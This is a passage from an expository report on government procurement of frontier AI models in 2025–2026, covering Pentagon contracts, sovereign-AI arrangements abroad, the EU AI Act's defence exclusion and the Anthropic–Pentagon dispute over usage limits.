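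Clark asked Congress to strengthen CAISI, the government's testing body, and in September he asked Congress to make it permanent by law. He also made clear that under the existing agreement Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models. In Bovens's terms, CAISI could obtain facts and form a judgement but could not impose a consequence. Clark wanted the tests kept secret because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. That is a sound technical reason, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good.

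Representative Seth Moulton asked which international rules on military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark replied that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions and that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited some uses outright. He did not mention autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance in his answer. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over those two subjects five months later (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

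The White House published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and welcomed the sections on power, government use and testing, but still wanted strict export controls. The administration instead decided that summer to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had its own case to make in Washington, and describing the chip as strategic was not enough to stop the sales. Clark told the committee in September that he was very concerned about the decision.

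### What changes in a government version

Anthropic and OpenAI described the products themselves in calmer language. Neither company mentioned China when it launched its government range in June 2025. OpenAI (2025) promised to cut red tape, and reported that Pennsylvania state employees in a ChatGPT trial had saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. OpenAI for Government brought the company's existing public sector work under one name. It offered ordinary ChatGPT in secure environments, custom national security models "on a limited basis", and advance notice of upcoming releases.

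Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models built for agencies that work with classified information. All 18 US intelligence agencies had them by the time of Clark's testimony. A government version like this can differ from the commercial one in three ways.

The first is hosting. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's infrastructure, and only people who work in classified environments can use it. Lehane wanted to go further by putting the weights of some custom models on the agencies' own premises, where the developer would find it much harder to detect or stop misuse.

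The model's behaviour changes as well. Developers train commercial models to decline certain requests, which can hinder legitimate intelligence work. An analyst studying a hostile state's chemical weapons may ask similar questions to someone who wants to build them. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified information and is better at relevant languages, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. It did not say how it had reduced the refusals, on which subjects, or by how much.

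Finally, a model may be trained on the agency's own data instead of relying on retrieval. Under its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic planned prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning further training that changes the weights. Lehane wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified datasets, for tasks such as classified nuclear work or analysing satellite imagery. A model trained on classified data may reveal that data, so the government would have a strong reason to keep the model away from outside testers.

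Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. It publishes long reports on the testing of its commercial models, but gave no results for Claude Gov in the announcement. Knowing that the model had passed the same tests would not be enough to judge its safety, because Anthropic had deliberately changed how it responds to sensitive requests. A reader would also need to know which changes in the scores the company had accepted, and why. The exceptions to its usage policy that Anthropic had agreed with each agency were not public either.

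### A $200 million ceiling and $2 million committed

The Pentagon made its largest AI purchases of 2025 through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to spread AI through the armed forces. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, "each with a $200M ceiling". OpenAI had announced its award a month earlier. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task.

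OpenAI and the Pentagon described their agreement differently. The examples in OpenAI's announcement were health care for service members, data on military programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence, which suggested that the work was mostly administrative. The Department of Defense's notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), covers national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that an OpenAI official said all uses had to follow the company's policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons. Both descriptions can be true, because much warfighting does not involve operating a weapon.

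The $200 million that news reports often gave as the price was a ceiling, the most the government can spend under an agreement without changing it. It can spend far less. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. The payment itself, called an outlay, comes later.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or one per cent of the ceiling, when it signed its agreement with OpenAI. The total was still $2.0 million on March 31, 2026, more than nine months later, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. By then the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. A companion agreement that began on July 15 also had $2.0 million obligated in August 2025. If all four companies started with the same sum, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million against combined ceilings of $800 million.

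A low first payment is common in defence contracting. On the day the Pentagon announced the OpenAI award, it also announced an aircraft electronics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and obligated less than $9 million of it. Breaking Defense had contrasted OpenAI's one-year deal with big technology contracts that run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the headline figure. The OpenAI deal came to look much like those contracts, with one per cent committed and an extra year added.

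US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, committed more money to OpenAI with much less publicity. According to HigherGov, it signed a one-year agreement in October 2025 for training on an AI platform and obligated the full $3.5 million. These figures leave out classified contracts and anything agencies paid for models through companies such as Palantir and Amazon, so nobody outside the government can say what it spent on frontier models that year. The public record suggests that the July awards were worth more to the companies as an introduction than as income. Even the full $200 million would have been two per cent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI was claiming.

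Developers were starting to work with some of the most sensitive parts of the US government. CDAO was already supplying generative models to military headquarters and building them into existing systems, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The week before the July awards, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the fields of research it expected to support.

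### A dollar per agency

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, negotiated the deals through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole executive branch for $1 per agency for a year, CDO Magazine (2025) reported. In the same month GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. That offer lasted up to a year and included technical support and new models as they came out, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic OneGov Deal to Deliver Claude AI to All Government Branches*. In September GSA added Meta's Llama to the programme.

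The companies charged only a nominal dollar, so they presumably expected to benefit in some other way. Within a year, staff can build their routines around a product and an agency can connect it to its files, which makes changing supplier expensive. The developer can then charge the agency a commercial price.

A price of one dollar also removes much of the usual reason to scrutinise a purchase. Agencies have to seek competing offers and justify the cost when they spend substantial sums, and auditors and congressional committees tend to concentrate on large spending. The more important decision, to put one company's model into the daily work of thousands of officials, can get little of this scrutiny because it involves hardly any money. Smaller companies that cannot afford to give their products away cannot compete on price. Anthropic's offer also extended to Congress and the courts, which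 would have to judge any dispute between the company and the executive branch.

These offers still had considerable advantages. An agency could try several models for a few dollars before committing, and having several suppliers made it less likely that any one of them would capture the whole government. The test will come at renewal, when agencies will either compare the products on price and quality or keep the one their staff have learned to use.

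In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, seven years after Google's staff forced the company out of Maven. The Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT would follow. A shared platform could make internal oversight easier because one office can keep records of how everyone uses the models, but the Pentagon decides whether the public learns anything from those records.

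### Prototype agreements and the case for speed

CDAO made the July awards through prototype "other transaction" agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts. Congress allows them partly to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work because of its paperwork.

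In an ordinary competition, the agency publishes what it needs and scores companies' offers against announced criteria. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and can examine the file and recommend that the agency run the competition again. This procedure answers all three of Bovens's questions, and it relies on a disappointed rival with a strong motive to find mistakes. When the agency uses an other transaction, the office will generally consider only whether the agency was entitled to use one, so a rival has much less chance of forcing the agency to defend its choice.

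HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as competed, through an open call for proposals. Neither HigherGov nor the official notice gives the number of bidders, though the notice does so for many of the ordinary contracts announced that day. In the same notice, the Pentagon called a $467 million Navy contract competitive although only one company had made an offer.

OpenAI's agreement is also exempt from the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors work out what they charge the government. The exemption matters less because the Pentagon agreed to a fixed amount, so OpenAI cannot pass on extra costs.

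If the Pentagon held a competition for the original agreement and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. The notice that announced OpenAI's award also lists a Navy contract worth up to $96 million with the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for wireless networks on ships. The Navy allowed no other bids, citing the exception for follow-on work from prototypes. A $2 million prototype can therefore decide who gets a much larger contract, and by then the main opportunity for rivals to object has passed.

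Supporters of these agreements say the ordinary process is too slow for AI. Lehane said the main federal security approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, with no clear evidence that the extra time better protected government data. Clark said that buying through intermediaries added 4 to 24 months, and that agencies had to seek approval again for each new version of a model. Developers were releasing new versions every few months, so an agency that waited 18 months would get a model its competitors had stopped using. CDAO said the awards showed that defence purchasing could "move at the speed of emerging technology".

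The companies were right that the delay causes problems. Staff who cannot get an approved model may use an unapproved one, as some military personnel had already done with ChatGPT. A small prototype is also a sensible way to buy something whose value nobody yet knows. The Pentagon tried four suppliers and could stop after spending about $2 million on each if the results were poor. A traditional competition would have required it to specify in advance what it wanted from a technology that was still changing.

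But a prototype agreement speeds up only the contracting, not the security approvals that Lehane and Clark complained of most, and their remedies for those carry risks. Clark wanted agencies to approve a whole family of models instead of each version. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Security approvals mostly cover the servers, not the model, so approving a family would not necessarily let a dangerous change through, but officials would have one fewer occasion when they must ask what is different about a new version.

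Clark also wanted government-wide terms that contained only the necessary parts of the federal purchasing rules. The standard clauses are long and sometimes pointless, but anyone can read them, and they apply to every supplier. Congress and the public may never see the terms that a developer and an agency negotiate. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that every use had to be consistent with its policies, but it could rewrite those policies on its own, as it had done in 2024.

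## 2025 and 2026: How models are sold to governments outside the United States

Unlike the Pentagon, a government that buys an AI model from abroad has to worry that the supplier might cut it off, either by choice or on orders from the supplier's own government. Developers use this worry to sell "sovereign AI", which roughly means a model that a government can run on its own soil and under its own law, without fear of losing it. French, Canadian and American companies all offer this, although the American ones remain subject to orders from the US government.

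### What a buyer can control

"Sovereign" is as loose a term as "strategic". It can refer to control over the data, the model's weights or the supplier, and a government can have one of these without the others.

The easiest form of control for governments to get is over where their data is stored. The developer serves the model from a data centre inside the country, so tax records and medical notes never cross the border. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can still require an American company to produce data it controls, even if the servers are in Paris.

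A government that holds a model's weights on its own machines can keep using the model after a dispute with the supplier, and can train it further without showing anyone its data. But the supplier can still withhold the next version, and the field is moving so fast that an old model quickly loses value.

Control over the supplier means the developer is subject to the buyer's own courts and takes no orders from another state. Few countries have a good enough developer for this.

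### Mistral and the French armed forces

France has more of this control than most countries. Its main developer, Mistral, is a Paris company founded in 2023. In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that AMIAD, its AI agency, had signed a first memorandum with Mistral. A three-year framework agreement took effect that December, and the ministry announced it on January 8, 2026. The agreement sets the terms for later orders but does not show how much the ministry will buy, and the ministry has not disclosed a value.

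Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the agreement covers the armed forces and several attached bodies. One of these, the Atomic Energy Commission, designs France's nuclear warheads. Mistral said it would run its models on "France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune them on defence data. In *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, Army Recognition expects soldiers to use the models to summarise orders, translate manuals and search maintenance records, though it partly infers this from Mistral's product range. Mistral's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also lists joint research on robotics and embedded systems, which is further from office work.

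"Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May 2026, in a report carried by Space War. At the time, defence brought in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, with contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. Mensch's position removes the risk of a supplier suspending service in a crisis, which worries military buyers, but it also removes a possible check on the military. Mistral may never see what soldiers ask a model that runs on the French defence ministry's machines, and it claims no right to judge their requests. That leaves oversight to French courts, auditors and members of parliament, who would have to get the facts from the ministry.

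Mensch argued for buying European before a National Assembly inquiry on May 12, 2026. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reports that he warned Europe had two years to avoid becoming a mere customer of American and Chinese suppliers. He also advised the army not to let Mythos, an Anthropic model that excels at finding software flaws, scan its code. He said the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse and that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*.

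Mensch sells the alternative, and only test results could establish that his models are as good. His point about dependence is stronger, because an army that relies on one model to find its weaknesses needs continued access to it when attackers may get an equally capable one. France still did not exclude American companies. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) listed France among the countries that had joined the company's cyber defence programme in the previous month.

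Mistral's independence has limits too. Its critical chips are American, as La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) points out, and Microsoft has committed to using part of the computing capacity Mistral is building in Europe. For governments outside France, Mistral is also a foreign supplier. Luxembourg's defence ministry has its own contract with Mistral, and The Decoder's *Luxembourg partners with Mistral AI to bring artificial intelligence to government and defense* reports that the government insisted on local hosting and management. In October 2026 France failed to win European money for Arcadia, a military command programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was too French for the time being.

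### Where the EU AI Act stops

The EU's AI Act protects Mistral's civilian customers but largely excludes its military ones, because it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. Legislators excluded these systems mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because they considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI.

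Suppose a developer sells the same general-purpose model to a defence ministry and a public hospital. The ministry uses it to summarise intelligence reports, and the hospital builds it into a system that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first.

The developer still has duties for the model itself because it has put the model on the European market for civilian use. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer must also test it for systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

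The hospital's system is high-risk under the Act because it is used for emergency triage. The high-risk rules did not yet apply in late 2026. Once they do, the system's maker will have to manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to keep the logs, assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights and assign trained staff to oversee the system.

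None of these system-level duties applies to the ministry's intelligence tool. But if the ministry lends the tool to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, that use comes under the Act, and the police must make sure it complies. A supplier that markets one finished product for both military and civilian use must also make the product comply, although the ministry's military use stays outside the Act.

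Under the duties that still apply, the AI Office can learn how the developer tested the original model, but not what the ministry asks the model. The developer can't report a serious incident on a military network if the ministry never tells it about the incident. It is also unclear whether these duties cover a version fine-tuned for one ministry and sold to nobody else, since the exclusion refers to AI systems and the duties apply to general-purpose models.

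### Cohere and Canada

Canada also has its own developer, but has promised it much less. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells models to businesses. The Canadian government finalised an investment in the company in March 2025, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the project would help meet "data sovereignty needs" (Government of Canada, 2025). In June the Canadian and British governments each signed a memorandum with Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

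On August 19, two Canadian ministers signed another memorandum with Cohere, to explore using its technology across the public service and to build up Canada's ability to export AI. In the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), one of the ministers, Joël Lightbound, hoped that sovereign AI would "protect our digital sovereignty". Gomez called AI leadership "a national imperative" that would strengthen national security. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government services* notes that the agreement is non-binding. The ministers did not announce where the models would run, who would hold the weights or what would happen if a foreign company bought Cohere.

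Cohere has since moved towards military customers. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Calian, a Canadian defence contractor. A Cohere executive told Vanguard, a defence magazine, that armed forces needed AI they could trust in "sovereign, mission-critical defence environments".

### Britain's memoranda and its renamed institute

Britain's best-known AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google. In 2025 the British government signed voluntary, legally non-binding memoranda with three American companies.

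| Company and date | What the two sides will explore | Work with the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 13 | Helping citizens find government information and services; securing the AI supply chain | Continued research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI, July 21 | AI across government, including justice, defence and security; data centres | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
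| Google DeepMind, December 11 | A "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum; AI for science | Priority access to frontier models; joint safety research |

OpenAI's agreement uses the language of sovereignty most. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) defines the goal of sovereign AI as ensuring that Britain continues to drive critical research and "participates actively" in developing the technology. By this definition, Britain could have sovereign AI without controlling any data, weights or supplier. The agreement does not guarantee that OpenAI will keep the service running if the US government objects.

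All three memoranda state that they do not prejudice future purchasing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (2025), which lasts 36 months, gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in later competitions. A company that works closely with officials still learns what they want. After signing the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic worked with the technology department, which then chose it to help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. This does not show that the choice was unfair, but competitors had reason to want a memorandum of their own.

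The technology department that signed these agreements also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests the same companies' models. The institute has no legal power to demand access, so Google's promise of priority access is valuable. But Google can withdraw it, and the department would then have to choose between pressing Google for access and keeping it as a partner in its economic growth plans.

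The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it on February 14, 2025. When it launched in November 2023, its planned work included biased outputs and effects on democratic institutions, as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of human control over AI. The 2025 announcement emphasized risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

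The UK AI Security Institute kept working on the safety of advanced models, so the headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, overstates the change. In December 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described Google DeepMind's new agreement with the institute as covering "foundational security and safety research". The institute mainly reduced its work on harms to society, so a person whom a biased model treats unfairly has less reason to expect it to study the problem.

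### OpenAI's national partners

OpenAI sells sovereignty more directly than the other American developers. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build data centres at home, to supply a customised ChatGPT to their citizens and to set up a joint fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partners would invest in Stargate, its data centre project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase. It argued that the programme would help the United States counter China, but Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI also needed to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off.

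A partner in this programme controls where its data is stored and little else. In a paper on security for the programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its models without its "direct approval", and said it was consulting the US officials who oversee export controls. It also said it would review the risks of each new model before installing it, because some might be too dangerous for certain sites. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they mean that a country could pay for a data centre and OpenAI could still decline to run its newest model there.

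The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the wider programme aims to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". This aim is contradictory, because it ties one government's sovereign capability to coordination with another. The choice of partner also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's presentation of the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, since the Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has since signed four more agreements with the company, one of them on government services.

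OpenAI has also set limits on how far a partner can change the model's behaviour. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) allows for local languages, laws and customs, and gives the example of a ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows their curriculum. But a government cannot alter the substance or balance of the facts. If local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This could protect citizens from censorship by their own government, but it gives an American company the final say, which is hard to call sovereignty.

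Governments that want the weights can use open-weight models instead. OpenAI published some in August 2025, and its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) recommended them to institutions whose data cannot leave the country. It also called AI models "a form of soft power" and expressed the hope that these ones would attract "swing states" to American technology. OpenAI's most capable models remain closed, however, so a government that wants to keep its own copy has to accept a weaker model than the ones it could rent.

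| Arrangement | Data | Weights | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the French armed forces | On France's own infrastructure | On French machines | French, but uses American chips |
| Cohere and Canada | Not announced | Not announced | Canadian |
| UK memoranda | Not settled | Not settled | American |
| OpenAI for Countries | In a local data centre | OpenAI controls access | American, coordinating with the US government |
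| OpenAI's open-weight models | Wherever the user runs them | Anyone can keep a copy | American, but cannot recall copies |

The US government's part in these sales has grown. In a technology memorandum, the United States and Britain commit to promoting exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*). OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile on November 17, 2026, and said that a US Commerce Department export programme was supporting the partnership. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and sets no level of investment. The Commerce Department also enforces export controls, and Europe's loss of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government can stop a sale as well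 as promote one.

### China and its own developers

China has capable AI developers, and its government has a great deal of power over them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering". Officials can review the security of models, require companies to register them, decide who gets computing power, and direct state-owned companies' purchases. The essay argues that Beijing can therefore make a private laboratory "function like a national asset" without taking it over, and that a takeover might drive away the researchers who made it valuable.

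The evidence for stricter control of staff comes only from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing has published no such order. The restrictions are plausible for a state that regards these people's knowledge as strategic, but their extent is unknown.

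Reporting on military procurement is slightly better supported. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not verify that count, but later that year it reported finding military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The Cairo Review's essay nevertheless finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in their country's military industry, and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

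Both accounts could be right, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A Chinese army unit can download the model and hire another contractor to install it, so a tender that mentions DeepSeek is evidence that the army wants the model, but not that the company helped. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutes. That would be direct involvement, but the only source for the allegation is this unnamed official, who works for a rival government.

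Open weights also give Chinese developers an advantage with foreign governments. According to the Cairo Review's essay, unpredictable American restrictions are likely to make Chinese models more attractive abroad, since a buyer can keep running a downloaded copy whatever Washington decides. Beijing could not recall that copy either, though it could stop its developers from publishing later models.

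## January to June 2026: The Pentagon rewrites the terms of use

Like foreign governments, the Pentagon feared that an American AI company might refuse it. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to stop accepting the conditions that developers attach to their models. In a memorandum on AI strategy to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

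With that term in a contract, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model. The developer can keep its public usage policy, but the policy no longer applies to this customer.

Hegseth's other instructions were mostly about speed. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between how a model behaves and what people intend). One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

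The Pentagon issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on January 12 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). "Department of War AI will not be woke," he said at SpaceX that month (Angelo, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*, 2026). The slogan mixes up two complaints that also share a paragraph of the memorandum, that developers train models to give ideologically slanted answers and that they forbid certain uses. These are separate issues, because a developer could remove the slant from its model and still forbid its use in weapons.

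### What a usage policy can block that the law does not

Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The law already restricts both uses, but it leaves gaps.

The surveillance gap concerns data that the government buys. Under current law, Amodei wrote, agencies can purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. For most of the history of surveillance, the labour needed to analyse such records limited their use. A capable model removes that limit because it can combine millions of scattered records into a profile of each person. If the purchase is lawful and no statute forbids the analysis, an "any lawful use" term permits this surveillance, which Anthropic's policy would have blocked.

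The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a statute. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials review certain weapons before the military develops and fields them.

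The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The phrase about human judgement also has no agreed meaning. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting.

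Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of how much this leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for tanks one by one or whether a person has to choose again. The same hardware can also count as autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but operators have made the final decision on each strike, a practice the military could change without modifying the drone.

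A fully autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's review and complied with the laws of war could therefore be lawful, and a supplier's policy might be the only rule keeping its model out of the weapon. The dispute was about permission for future use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any other frontier model in such weapons.

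### From the meeting to the refusal

By February 2026 the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and relied on it for this work, according to Amodei. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* says Anthropic was, until recently, the only AI vendor approved for classified military work. The Associated Press found that it was also the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. Anthropic had not accepted the terms that Hegseth now wanted from everyone, and the Pentagon could not easily replace it on its most sensitive systems.

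Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, and Amodei went through the two limits (Wang and Flaherty, 2026, *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology*). Hegseth gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to allow use of the models "for all legal purposes" (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). A person familiar with the meeting said Anthropic would otherwise lose its contract (PBS News, 2026, *AP report*).

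Officials also threatened two harsher measures. The first was to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from defence systems and contractors' work. The second was to compel Anthropic to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs. Fortune (2026) judged that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract but that the ultimatum put much more of its business at risk.

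The Pentagon offered revised wording during the week. Anthropic said the new wording made virtually no progress on either limit. On Thursday, February 26, a day before the deadline, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one was based on Anthropic being a danger and the other on Claude being essential. A supplier can be both, because an army that depends on one company's product has good reason to fear that company's objections. But the government could not expel Claude from its systems and also force Anthropic to keep supplying it. This makes it more likely that officials chose the threats to influence the negotiation than that they had identified a specific risk.

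On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which the company challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### Who should decide

The administration's main argument is that democratic authority over the armed forces runs from the voters through the president they elect to the people who fight, and that a software company has no place in that line. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. If a president misuses the military, voters can remove him and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out the head of Anthropic. Company rules would also be difficult in practice, because commanders who use several companies' models would have to remember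 which one forbids what, and could not be sure how a supplier would interpret its own rule during a war.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In an interview cited in PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*, he estimated that the company had no objection to 98 or 99 per cent of military uses. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier whose views were closer to its own.

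Amodei defended the limit on surveillance with a political argument, that the law had fallen behind what AI can do and a company should not help the government exploit the gap. His argument for the limit on weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Testing could at least partly settle the question of reliability, and Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on it.

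The argument from democracy is strongest against a supplier that vetoes individual operations or withdraws its product during a war. Anthropic had done neither. It wanted two limits on use that both sides would know in advance, and Amodei said its contracts with the Pentagon had never included either of the uses it wanted to rule out. Declining to sell something is different from overruling the buyer, but the difference is smaller when the buyer has no other supplier on its classified networks.

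The argument also leaves out Congress. Legislators had not voted to allow either practice, so where the law leaves a gap, an "any lawful use" term lets the executive branch decide alone. Anthropic's answer has a weakness too, because a company that fills gaps in the law can change its mind without asking anyone, as OpenAI and Google did when they dropped their restrictions on military work. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, concludes that Congress should set the limits. His argument appears in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations.

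### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It still agreed that the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, explains how the company thinks it can keep its limits under those terms. OpenAI relies on contract clauses, technical controls and its own security-cleared staff, who work alongside the military.

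The weapons clause is weaker than the limit it is supposed to protect. It bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's system direct autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that, apart from obeying the law, the Pentagon had promised only to follow its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants.

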